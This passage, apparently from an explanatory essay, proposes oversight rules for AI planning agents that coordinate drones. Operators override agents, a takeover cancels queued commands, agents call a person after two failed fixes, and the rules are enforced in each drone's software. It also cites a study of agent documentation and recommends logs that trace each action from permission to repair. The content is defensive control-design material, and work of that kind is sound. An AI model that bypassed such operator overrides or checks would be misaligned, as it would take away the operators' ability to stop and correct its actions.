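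For the valley, the order of priority could be short enough to memorise. Each drone's avoidance system takes priority in the last seconds before a collision. At all other times the operator overrides the planning agent, and taking control of a drone cancels every command the agents have queued for it. After two failed attempts to fix a problem, the agents stop and call the operator. Each drone's own software should enforce these rules, because an operator in a hurry should not need a planning agent's agreement.

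Logs help only if a person can follow them. Of the documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only six clearly showed where a check could stop an action, and only two clearly showed how to recover from a bad one. Their sample favoured documents with technical detail and did not cover controls that companies keep private. They recommend tracing an action from the permission behind it to its repair. For drone B's route, one entry could link the operator's instruction, the map the planning agent used, the check that approved the route, B's actual path and the command that would bring B back. An operator taking over in a hurry could read the last few such entries in the time it would take to find the right line in a complete log.
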